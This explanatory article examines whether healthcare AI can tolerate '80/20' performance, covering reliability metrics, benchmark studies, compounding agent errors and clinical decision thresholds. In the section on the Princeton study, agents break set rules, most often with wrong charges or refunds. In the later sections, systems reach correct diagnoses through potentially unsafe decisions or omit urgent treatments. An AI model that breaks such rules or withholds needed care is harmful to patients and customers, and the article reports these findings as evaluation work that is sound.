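# Healthcare as an early proving ground for AI reliability, and whether high-stakes work can tolerate 80/20 performance

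## The claim that healthcare will solve the hardest AI reliability problems first

Hospitals, clinics and patients use artificial intelligence (AI) to write medical notes, read scans, suggest treatments and renew prescriptions. Its mistakes can injure or kill people. Some developers argue that healthcare therefore cannot tolerate AI that is right only most of the time, so it will force them to learn how to make AI reliable, which will benefit other industries. Reliability here means performing well on average, behaving consistently, coping with unusual cases and doing little damage when the system fails.

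Janie Lee, head of product at the medical software company Abridge, made this argument on the podcast Latent Space in May 2026. Lee had joined the company expecting healthcare to be at the tail end of AI innovation, but came to think it is "where some of the hardest AI problems will get solved first" because the bar is so high. Lee's examples were evaluations that allow zero errors and tasks with many steps and very little tolerance for mistakes. Lee said the innovation will happen in healthcare "because we have to or else we can't ship". Lee answered "80/20 doesn't work here" when the co-host Jacob Effron remarked that in other fields one would rather start with the problems where 80% is good enough.

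Lee speaks for a vendor, Abridge, whose first product was an AI scribe, software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the clinical note. According to *Abridge wants to be the operating system for medicine* (Lazarus, 2026), more than 300 health systems use Abridge's platform for over 100 million conversations a year, and investors valued the company at $5.3 billion in April 2026. Effron was not a neutral questioner either, since the show notes to Latent Space's *AI-Native Healthcare* mention Effron's seat on Abridge's board. When the other host asked for specifics, Lee described how Abridge works (it puts doctors with technical skills on its product teams and tests heavily before release) but gave no example of a problem that healthcare had solved first. The claim is therefore a forecast by an interested party, though it may still be right.

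A second version of the claim comes from researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Universal Medical Intelligence*, a February 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, OpenAI's head of health AI, Karan Singhal, argued that medicine gives alignment researchers concrete problems, whereas much of the field's ambitious work had used simplified settings.

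### The argument in four premises

Lee's version took under a minute to say. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Errors in healthcare cost too much for products that are only mostly right.
2. Developers therefore cannot release a healthcare product without stronger reliability than other fields demand.
3. Developers therefore work out the methods for strong reliability in healthcare first.
4. Those methods then work elsewhere.

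Lee came close to saying the first three outright. The fourth appears only in the show notes, as a suggestion that high-stakes domains may drive AI forward.

The best illustration of premise 1 came from Lee's colleague Chaitanya Asawa, who works on clinical decision support at Abridge and was previously an engineer at Glean, which sells office search software. Asawa told Latent Space that if Glean got a question wrong, it "wasn't the end of the world in most cases". In healthcare a wrong answer can be fatal, for example if it leads someone to prescribe a drug to which the patient is allergic. Even if the two systems erred equally often, the healthcare errors would do more harm. An office worker who gets last year's travel policy will probably notice and lose ten minutes, while the allergic patient may have swallowed the drug before anyone notices the mistake.

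Asawa compares a mild office error with one of the worst clinical errors, but healthcare has mild errors too. In the transcript at StationLM's *AI-Native Healthcare* (2026), Lee recalls feedback from users who would refuse the tool unless it put two spaces between sentences. Outside healthcare, search software could give an engineer at a chemical plant an outdated shutdown procedure. Rare errors can also be expensive in other industries. Lee had worked on pricing models at the property company Opendoor, where a single outlier wiped out the margin on 30 other properties. The stakes depend more on the task than on the industry, so premise 1 is safe only for some of what healthcare software does.

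Premise 2 has a different weakness. A developer can release an imperfect product if someone else catches its mistakes, and in medicine a clinician is usually there to do that. How reliable a product must be before release also depends on the customer. Lee said that a substantial set of Abridge's customers take new features before general release because they have "a higher tolerance", but added that the bar for these early versions remains high.

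Even a developer that needs better reliability can get it without inventing new methods, by narrowing the product, hiring reviewers or waiting for a better general-purpose model. Asawa expects off-the-shelf models to keep improving at health questions and considers this good for Abridge, which combines them with its own. Another industry may also solve these problems sooner, which would contradict the word "first" in premise 3. Asawa's own example for releasing new features gradually was the self-driving car company Waymo.

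On premise 4, Lee said that Abridge has to define a good note separately for each specialty, since a complete and billable dermatology note differs from one in primary care. If adapting a method from one hospital department to another takes that much work, adapting it to a law firm or a bank may take considerably more.

### Three meanings of "80/20"

The phrase "80/20" comes from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about 80% of results come from 20% of causes. People who build AI products use it loosely to mean three different things, and one can be acceptable in a field where another is not.

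"80/20 performance" can mean that a system is right about 80% of the time. No hospital pharmacy would keep software that chose the wrong dose for one patient in five. But a pharmacy might welcome software that correctly handled the simple 80% of orders and sent the rest to a pharmacist.

It can also mean a product that its maker releases once the easy 80% of the work is done. Office software is often released this way; Asawa recalled earlier jobs in which a product went from a first trial to general release within a week. A regulator would reject a prescribing tool that still lacked a check for drug interactions, but could approve the finished tool on condition that it left difficult cases to doctors.

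In the third meaning, the system handles the easy 80% of cases and refers the rest to someone else. Medicine has long worked this way, with general practitioners referring harder cases to specialists. Weather forecasting could not, because farmers tolerate a forecast that is right four days in five but would have no use for one that was unavailable on the fifth day, when a storm is coming.

These meanings can describe systems with very different error rates. If a system answers all of 100 requests and is right 80% of the time, it gives 20 people a wrong answer. If it answers 80, passes the other 20 to a doctor and makes one mistake in the 80, it gives one person a wrong answer. The share of cases a system handles itself is called its coverage, and a system with 80% coverage can have almost any error rate.

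In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for real patients. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called it the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. In the early results, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, TechTarget reported. That split is close to 80/20 in the third meaning. The physicians who reviewed the software's recommendations agreed with 91% of them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. However, that figure comes from a small sample, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians.

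Lee was answering a remark about problems where 80% is good enough, so Lee was presumably objecting to products that are only mostly right or half finished. Nothing in the exchange counts against a system that handles the easy cases and passes on the rest.

### What healthcare AI does, and who sees its output first

How much an error matters depends heavily on whether anyone with medical training looks at the output before it takes effect. Whether this happens varies widely by type of product.

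A clinician checks an AI scribe's note before it is final. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, which describes the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, sets out the usual arrangement: with consent, the tool records the conversation, a large language model (a program that generates text) turns the recording into a draft note, and the clinician reviews, edits and signs it. The software converts sound to digital data, then to text, and then reshapes the text into a document, as Kuhn (2026) explains in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* points out that because the software interprets as well as transcribes, it can omit details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up.

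Some of these errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a draft in which the stomach drug pantoprazole appeared as "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Others look like ordinary medical prose. After one patient described a history of cancer, the draft advised the patient to continue chemotherapy. Clinicians are responsible for whatever they sign, and any error they miss enters the permanent record, where the next doctor will read it.

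Image readers analyse scans and mark or measure possible signs of disease, usually for a radiologist viewing the same scan. They are the most established kind of medical AI. Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) counted 1,039 radiology products, nearly 80% of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised.

Decision-support tools help clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment. In the conference talk *From Ambient Documentation to Clinical Intelligence*, Asawa (2026) gave the example of a doctor who asks whether a patient meets the criteria for febrile neutropenia, a fever combined with a dangerously low count of certain white blood cells. The tool answers using the patient's laboratory values, the conversation in the room, guidelines and journals. The doctor sees the answer before acting on it, but has less to check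 it against than with a note, because the doctor heard the conversation that a note describes but may not have read the journals.

Health chatbots answer patients with no clinician in between, so the only person who checks the answer is the patient, who did not already know it. Fierce Healthcare reported that more than 230 million people a week ask OpenAI's ChatGPT health and wellness questions.

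Agents go further and take a series of actions with other software. Doctronic's system in Utah, for example, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Under the trial plan Healthesystems describes, a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards. A mistake that a physician would have stopped in the first phase could reach a patient in the second, even if the software had not changed.

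In May 2026, the American Medical Association revised its terms for these differences, which accompany the codes American doctors use to describe their services. *CPT Appendix S* classes software as assistive if it supplies relevant data and leaves the interpretation to a clinician, augmentative if it derives something new, such as a risk score, and autonomous if it reaches a clinical conclusion by itself. Autonomous software has three levels. At level I, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation. At level II, the physician gets a reasonable chance to stop the action before it happens. At level III, the software starts the action itself and continues unless a physician steps in.

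Abridge began with notes, and its platform now also generates billing codes and orders. *Abridge Scales Clinical Intelligence Agent Enterprise-Wide Across 300+ Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company was extending a decision-support agent to all of its more than 300 health systems. "The bar" in Lee's argument therefore differs between tasks, even within one company, and Abridge built its business on a product whose every output requires a signature.

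### Sensitivity, specificity and ground truth

Clinicians rarely judge a test by a single figure such as "80% accurate", because a test can be wrong in two ways that do different harm. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

If an image reader with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom have a disease, it will find 90 of the sick people and miss 10. It will correctly clear 720 of the 900 healthy people and raise false alarms for the other 180. It is right in 810 cases, so its accuracy is 81%. A program that declared everybody healthy would be 90% accurate, but all 100 sick people would go untreated. Whether 81% accuracy is tolerable depends on how much the errors could harm the 10 patients who were missed and the 180 people who received false alarms.

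All of these figures depend on a ground truth, the correct answer against which each output is scored. Sometimes a good one exists. A biopsy can show whether a shadow on a scan was cancer, and a recording shows what the patient said. Treatment advice is harder to score. Asawa said that checking a clinical answer is about as hard as producing one, unlike in Sudoku, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Many replies to the same question can also be acceptable. Abridge therefore has physicians list what a good reply should contain and scores its software against that list. The score measures agreement with those physicians, so software that repeats their mistakes is still marked correct.

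## Why two systems with 80% accuracy can differ in reliability

Accuracy is an average, so it does not show which cases a system gets wrong, or whether it would get the same cases wrong tomorrow. Suppose a hospital gives two systems the same 100 tasks and runs each task five times. System A always solves the same 80 tasks and always fails the other 20. System B has an 80% chance of solving any task on any run. Both are 80% accurate, but A solves 80 tasks on all five runs, while B solves only about 33 on all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

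Staff can learn where A goes wrong. If its 20 failures all involve doses for children, the hospital can send those cases to a pharmacist and let A handle the rest. B's failures could turn up anywhere, including in a task it solved yesterday, so somebody has to check all its work. Repetition does help B, though. If the hospital ran it five times on a yes-or-no question and took the majority answer, B would be right 94% of the time, while A would stay at 80%. But the vote has to happen before an agent acts on the answer, for example by sending a prescription.

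Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turned this difference into a number. For each task they take p, the share of repeated runs in which the system succeeds. Outcome consistency is the average of a simple expression over all T tasks:

C = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

The squared term is 1 if the system always succeeds or always fails at a task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. System A scores 1, and System B scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A system that failed every task every time would also score 1, so the measure is of little use without accuracy. Measuring over only five runs also makes an erratic system look steadier than it is. B would sometimes get all five right by luck, so its measured score would average about 0.49 rather than 0.36.

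### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Outcome consistency is one of 12 measures in the paper. The paper, by researchers at Princeton University, groups the measures under four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

Consistency covers how a system works as well as whether it succeeds. One measure compares the types of actions an agent takes on repeated runs, and another compares their order. A third compares how long the runs take and how much they cost. An agent that reaches the right answer through different steps each time is harder to audit, and its failures are harder to anticipate.

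Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers measure it by dividing accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, capping the result at 1. They calculate this ratio for technical faults, such as a database that times out, for harmless format changes, such as a new way of writing dates, and for rephrased instructions. A prescribing agent that understood "stop the metformin" but mishandled "take her off metformin" would do badly on rephrased instructions.

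Predictability is how well a system's stated confidence helps people tell its successes from its failures. It has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches accuracy. When a perfectly calibrated system gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. To measure calibration, the researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, average the gaps (weighted by the number of answers) and subtract the result from 1. Discrimination is how consistently successes get higher confidence than failures. The score is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, so random ratings would score about 0.5.

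A system's confidence ratings can be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Imagine a system that is right in 80 cases out of 100 and states 80% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its ratings can't help anyone find the 20 errors. A second system, also right in 80 cases, states 95% confidence for every correct answer and 30% for every wrong one. Its calibration score is 0.90, below the first system's 1.00, because those two groups of answers were actually right 100% and 0% of the time. Yet a hospital could catch every error by having a doctor check the low-confidence cases. The Brier score, calculated here as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), reflects both properties. The first system scores 0.84 and the second 0.98.

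The paper defines safety narrowly as how often an agent breaks set rules and how much harm the violations could do. The researchers give each task's worst violation a weight of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium or 1 for high. To get the safety score, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average weight of those violations and subtract the result from 1.

Their overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They left safety out because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average. Their safety score has the same problem, since an agent with severe violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one with minor violations in 4%. For a hospital, the number of severe violations is more informative than either score.

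### What improved between 2024 and 2026

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Another group had earlier found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

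Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also wrote five paraphrases of each task, with typos and abbreviations, gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing, and changed the format of data and tools. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They used a language model to judge the safety violations.

Accuracy rose steadily over the period, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The dimensions moved differently:

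- **Consistency:** Outcome consistency stayed low across all models. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to solve a task.
- **Robustness:** Most models already coped well with faults and format changes. Rephrased instructions still caused trouble for many, especially on GAIA.
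- **Predictability:** Calibration improved noticeably, most of all in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- **Safety:** Recent models broke rules less often, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Discrimination on τ-bench improved from a low base. For most models, handing a person the tasks the model was least confident about would have worked no better than handing over tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did better than chance, and the difference was modest.

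Removing the faulty τ-bench tasks raised the predictability scores of almost all agents. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident. Tests of medical AI can have the same problem because their ground truth is often disputed.

Neither set of tasks is medical, and the airline set has only 26. The researchers also tested only one way of turning a model into an agent on each benchmark, and they acknowledge that another could give different results. The study is good evidence that accuracy and reliability can vary independently, but it cannot show how reliable any of these models would be in a clinic.

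### Whether better models make the distinction redundant

Two models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability unless both are perfect. If a model fails on an identifiable set of tasks, its developer can fix those failures or keep the model from attempting those tasks, which is impossible if the failures change from run to run. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate model would also be reliable, since it would always be consistent and could truthfully state 100% confidence. But they point out that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and that models will probably remain imperfect for the foreseeable future because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks.

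The last point is weaker for medicine than for AI research. A harder benchmark does not make it harder to renew a blood-pressure prescription, so a model might come close to perfection on a fixed routine task. High accuracy also limits how inconsistent a system can be. At 80% accuracy, outcome consistency cannot fall below 0.36, which is system B's score. At 99% accuracy, the minimum is 0.96. The objection is therefore partly right about consistency. But accuracy does not measure the severity of errors, and the remaining 1% could be trivial or fatal.

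One paper argues that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone.

The newest model in the study, Gemini 3.5 Flash, dates from May 2026, so the results don't cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, or anything Google and Anthropic have released since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has more recent results, though on much simpler tasks. Its benchmark has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and the researchers ran them repeatedly on 18 models.

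The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when the researchers required consistently correct answers across repeated runs and all the variants in a family. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this stricter measure, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

These figures probably overstate how often models slip on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only starting prompts that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. Even so, they give the objection some support. The researchers compared how many families each model solved at least once with how many it solved every time. The gap was between 7.6 and 19.5 percentage points for the top five of the 18 models, but as large as 80.1 points among the others. Better models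 were much more consistent on these tasks, though not perfectly so. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with perception than with text.

### Measuring the worst answer in medicine

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in May 2025, is the best-known test of how AI answers health questions. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and about 49,000 criteria for judging the replies, such as whether a reply includes an essential fact or sends the user to a doctor when necessary. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop the test. A language model applies the criteria, which causes problems.

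HealthBench also has a measure of reliability called worst-of-N. The tester runs the same conversation N times and keeps the lowest score. If three replies to a question about chest pain score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.40, their average is 0.72 but the worst-of-3 score is 0.40. A patient usually asks once and could get any of the three replies.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Action Gap by Evaluating LLMs in Dynamic Dental Clinical Scenarios* (2026) applies the same idea to dentistry. It runs 74 cases ten times each, draws k of the ten scores for each case, keeps the lowest and averages these minimums across cases. On pass/fail tasks, this average equals the share of tasks a system passes in all k runs. System A's worst-of-5 score would be 80% and system B's 33%. The score can only fall or stay level as k rises, so comparisons make sense only at the same k.

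*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that leading models doubled their average scores on HealthBench within a year, but that their worst-case performance was a third lower. OpenAI's Karan Singhal was more optimistic on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that o3's worst performance was far better than the best performance of the older GPT-4o. Both statements can be true, since a model's worst answers can improve greatly and still be much worse than its typical ones.

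Later results are mostly average scores. GPT-4o scored zero on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, and OpenAI's best models had reached around 40% by February 2026, according to Singhal. OpenAI has since released HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks from clinicians' own conversations. GPT-5.4 scored 0.481 on it, according to *MDIA* (2026), which also notes that a company may have a conflict of interest when it both sells models and provides the benchmark.

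Worst-of-N scoring can also give too little weight to a single dangerous reply. In the dental version, the tester takes the lowest score for each case and then averages these scores across cases. In a set of 5,000 conversations, one potentially fatal reply would therefore lower the final score by at most 0.02 percentage points.

Singhal also explained why researchers now rely on repeated runs. With older models, they could ask multiple-choice questions and compare the probabilities the model gave its answers with how often those answers were correct. Current models write out their reasoning first and often give answers several paragraphs long, so no single probability corresponds to the answer being correct. Running the model 20 times on the same question shows whether its answers vary. But this tests consistency and can miss overconfidence, because system A would give the same wrong answer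 all 20 times.

In real clinical work, a system's results can vary widely between runs on the same patient. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that reviewed the medication of patients in the UK's National Health Service. The researchers ran it ten times per patient on identical data and scored each review. The scores were highly consistent (defined as a standard deviation below 0.1) for only 27 of 190 patients (14%). The scoring software was about five times more consistent, so most of the variation came from the reviews themselves.

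Agents that carry out medical tasks fall somewhere between systems A and B. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 tasks based on real consultations between family doctors and specialists. The agents had to search a patient's electronic record, decide what to do, place orders and write up the plan. The best model, GPT-5.5, completed 46% of tasks on a single attempt. Over three attempts, it completed 57% at least once and 28% every time. With the same 46% chance on every task, those last two figures would have been about 85% and 10%. GPT-5.5 was therefore dependable on some tasks, but it failed all three attempts on 43% and had mixed results on 29%.

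### How errors compound over many steps

An agent's work consists of many steps, so a small error rate per step can add up. If a task requires all 20 of its steps to succeed, and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the agent will complete the task only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). To complete 99% of such tasks, it would need to get each step right 99.95% of the time, or make one error in 2,000 steps. Tasks in PhysicianBench took an average of 27 calls to software tools. If each call had the same 95% success rate, an agent would complete a task of that length 25% of the time.

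An agent that is 95% accurate per step would complete only 36% of 20-step tasks if its errors were independent. This calculation is a useful warning that 95% may not be enough, but its assumptions rarely hold, because errors often have a common cause. If an agent misreads the patient's record in 5% of tasks, gets every step wrong in those tasks, and gets every step right in the rest, it is still 95% accurate per step but completes 95% of tasks.

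An agent or a person can also catch an error before it matters. If they catch and repair nine out of ten, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 5% to 0.5% per step, and 90% of 20-step tasks succeed. Some steps only check others, so a longer process can be more reliable than a short one. In PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task and Claude Opus 4.7 about 16, yet GPT-5.5 completed far more tasks. Liu and colleagues suggest that it searched the records more thoroughly. More calls do not guarantee success, since Kimi-K2.6 also made about 42 per task and completed only 17% of tasks.

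Early errors can also cause later ones. Many of the faults that Liu and colleagues found in the agents' written notes came from mistakes earlier in the task. If one wrong step already fails the task, these later errors do not change the success rate, but they can increase the harm. A misread kidney test might lead to the wrong dose, then a wrong order, then a note that makes the order look justified. Rabanser and colleagues list how errors build up over long tasks as an open research question.

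### Correct diagnoses reached through unsafe decisions

The measures so far score the result of a task, except those that compare actions or check for broken rules. In medicine, the steps themselves can also harm patients. A patient with a heart attack needs certain drugs on the first day, and a correct diagnosis at discharge does not make up for withholding them.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, looked for such cases. They took 96 heart patients' admissions to a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 from the US database MIMIC-IV and 108 written cases from the public collection ASCENT. They replayed each case in stages, giving the AI system only the evidence available at that point. At every stage, the system had to recommend tests, treatment and whether to discharge the patient.

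A language model rated all the decisions for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). To correct its ratings, three annotators with clinical backgrounds independently scored every decision in a sample of 300 replays, and senior physicians settled the largest disagreements. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if it scored 2 or more.

Of the replays of Chinese admissions that ended in an acceptable diagnosis, 55.2% included at least one potentially unsafe decision (95% interval: 42.9% to 66.9%). The figure was 76.2% for MIMIC-IV and 39.6% for ASCENT. These two cannot be compared directly with the first because the researchers ran the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only on the Chinese cases. Data-use rules prohibited using it on MIMIC-IV.

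GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays, but 35.2% of those included a potentially unsafe decision. It therefore reached an acceptable diagnosis without a potentially unsafe decision in only about 59% of replays. The systems also ranked differently on diagnosis than on safety. Gemma-3-27B reached an acceptable diagnosis more often than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but more often by an unsafe route.

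Part of the explanation is that the risk of error compounds over an admission. In the Chinese cases, roughly a quarter of individual decisions were potentially unsafe, and an admission had nearly five decision points on average, so more than half of the replays contained at least one potentially unsafe decision. The most common fault was leaving out something urgent. Liu and colleagues had found a similar pattern in PhysicianBench, where the two best models seldom reached a plainly wrong conclusion but often omitted a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning.

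No patient was harmed in these replays, and the ratings describe what could have happened if staff had followed the advice. In a real ward, a doctor or nurse would probably have given many of the missing drugs without prompting, so the results are most worrying for systems that act alone.

The researchers also tested what happens when somebody catches an error. They replayed the two stages after each of 150 first errors, varying the feedback. Telling the system only that its decision was rejected and it should reconsider fixed 24.8% of the errors. Explaining the problem, the right action and the reason for it fixed 73.6%. However, a new, unrelated unsafe problem followed 30.2% of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. Chen and colleagues think that systems sometimes held on to a correction after new test results had made it out of date. Catching errors reduces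 compounding, but by less than the simple calculation suggests, because some repairs lead to new errors.

All these percentages depend on what counts as harmful, and clinicians disagree about that. In a pilot, ten annotators rated the same 50 errors. Their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model rated 50% of all decisions potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% based on the clinicians' ratings.

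## How to work out whether an error rate is acceptable

Whether an error rate of 20% is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do, how much the correct answers help, and what would happen without the system. Doctors faced this problem long before AI, because they often have to choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Decision analysis, which weighs the possible results of each choice by their probability, lets them calculate how much error to accept.

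### When to treat a patient who may not be ill

In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method for deciding whether to treat someone who may or may not have a disease. Let B be the benefit of treating an ill person and H the harm of treating a healthy one, both on the same scale. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H. The doctor should treat if the benefit is larger:

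p × B > (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to p > H / (H + B)

The fraction H / (H + B) is the treatment threshold. Habbema (1995), in *Clinical decision theory*, calculated it for a patient who may have a deep vein thrombosis, a clot that can break loose and block blood flow to the lungs. Habbema estimated that 10% of patients with a clot die soon without treatment, compared with 2% on blood thinners. The drugs also cause fatal bleeding in 1% of patients without a clot. B is therefore 8 percentage points and H is 1, so the threshold is 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11%.

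If a doctor treats nine patients who each have an 11% chance of a clot, about eight of them will have taken the drug for nothing, an error rate of 89%. Yet the expected number of deaths is no higher than if the doctor had treated nobody. If the treatment instead did eight times as much harm to healthy people as good to ill ones, the threshold for treating would be an 89% chance of a clot, and the doctor could accept only one needless treatment in nine.

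The calculation is useful even without exact values. If the benefit is between 5 and 15 times the harm, the threshold is between about 6% and 17%. A doctor whose patient has a 40% chance of a clot can prescribe the drug without knowing the exact ratio. For a patient with a 10% chance, the choice is less clear, and Habbema says that considerations other than short-term mortality become more important.

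### Net benefit across 1,000 people

To judge a test or an AI system, a hospital has to add up its results over many patients. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a measure for this in 2006, called net benefit. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula:

Net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true positives (ill people the test flags), FP is the number of false positives (healthy people it flags), n is the number of people tested and t is the treatment threshold. Because t equals H / (H + B), the last term equals H/B. The formula therefore counts each ill person found as 1 and subtracts the harm of each false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding an ill person.

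The threshold reflects a judgement about how much worse one kind of error is than the other. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as performing an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the threshold is 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%.

Suppose a hospital uses a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity on 1,000 people, of whom 10 are ill. The test finds 8 of them and misses 2. It also raises false alarms for 198 of the 990 healthy people. It gives the correct result for 800 people, so its accuracy is 80%.

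If the people the test flags only have to come back for a blood test, doctors might accept 49 needless blood tests to find one ill person, which corresponds to a threshold of 2%. The 198 false alarms then offset the benefit of finding about 4 of the 8 people (198 / 49 ≈ 4). That leaves a net benefit of about 4 per 1,000 (+0.004), so using the test is better than doing nothing.

If the people the test flags have a biopsy instead, doctors might accept only 9 needless biopsies for each ill person found, which is a threshold of 10%. The 198 false alarms would then be acceptable only if the test found at least 22 ill people (198 / 9 = 22), and it found 8. The net benefit is −0.014, so the same test with the same errors does more harm than good.

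| Threshold | False alarms worth accepting per ill person found | Net benefit of using the test | Net benefit of treating everyone | Net benefit of treating nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | +0.008 | +0.009 | 0 |
| 2% | 49 | +0.004 | −0.010 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −0.014 | −0.100 | 0 |

The test is worth using only if the threshold is between about 0.25% and 3.9%. Of the 206 people it flags, 8 (3.9%) are ill, which is too few to justify acting on a flag if the threshold is higher. Of the 794 people it clears, 2 (0.25%) are ill, so if the threshold is lower, doctors should treat everyone without testing.

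If 1% of patients are ill, software that declared everybody healthy would be 99% accurate, but its net benefit would be zero. At a threshold of 2%, the test's net benefit is above zero, so the hospital should prefer the test.

The number of ill people matters too. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* expresses net benefit in terms of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence (the share of people who have the disease). If the hospital moves the test to a specialist clinic where 100 people in 1,000 are ill, the test will find 80 of them and raise 180 false alarms. Net benefit at the 10% threshold is then +0.060, so a test that did harm in general screening is useful in the clinic, even though its error rates among ill and healthy people are the same.

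Common measures of accuracy do not reflect these differences. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes a model's accuracy from its usefulness. The Youden index, a standard measure of accuracy, is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. For this test, it is 0.6 in both settings and at every threshold.

Measuring discrimination and calibration can also leave a doctor unsure which model to use. *Decision curve analysis* describes two models that predict whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had better discrimination (0.67 compared with 0.61) but worse calibration. Net benefit combines both properties in one figure for each threshold that a doctor or patient might reasonably choose.

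### The harm of doing nothing

Treating nobody is the baseline, so it scores zero, but it leaves ten people ill. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) measured the harm that inaction could do as well as the harm from AI advice. They built a benchmark from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford Health Care, changing details to hide the patients' identities. Across the 100 cases, they listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug.

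Three physicians rated every action from 1 (clearly inappropriate) to 9 (clearly appropriate). A system made an error of omission if it left out an action rated 7 or higher, and an error of commission if it recommended one rated 3 or lower. The researchers counted an error as severe only if all three physicians agreed that it was.

The 2026 version of the study tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools. Their advice risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools, which search medical sources before answering, had the lowest rates. A hypothetical adviser that recommended nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the systems' severe errors were omissions, so a benchmark that counted only bad recommendations would have missed most of these errors and given a perfect score to the adviser that recommended nothing.

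Even the worst system beat doing nothing, but that is a weak test, because a patient whose doctor has no AI still gets the doctor's own plan and, in time, a specialist's. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran a randomised study with 101 generalist physicians. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still below those of many AI systems working alone. The physicians often left out GPT-5.4's good suggestions.

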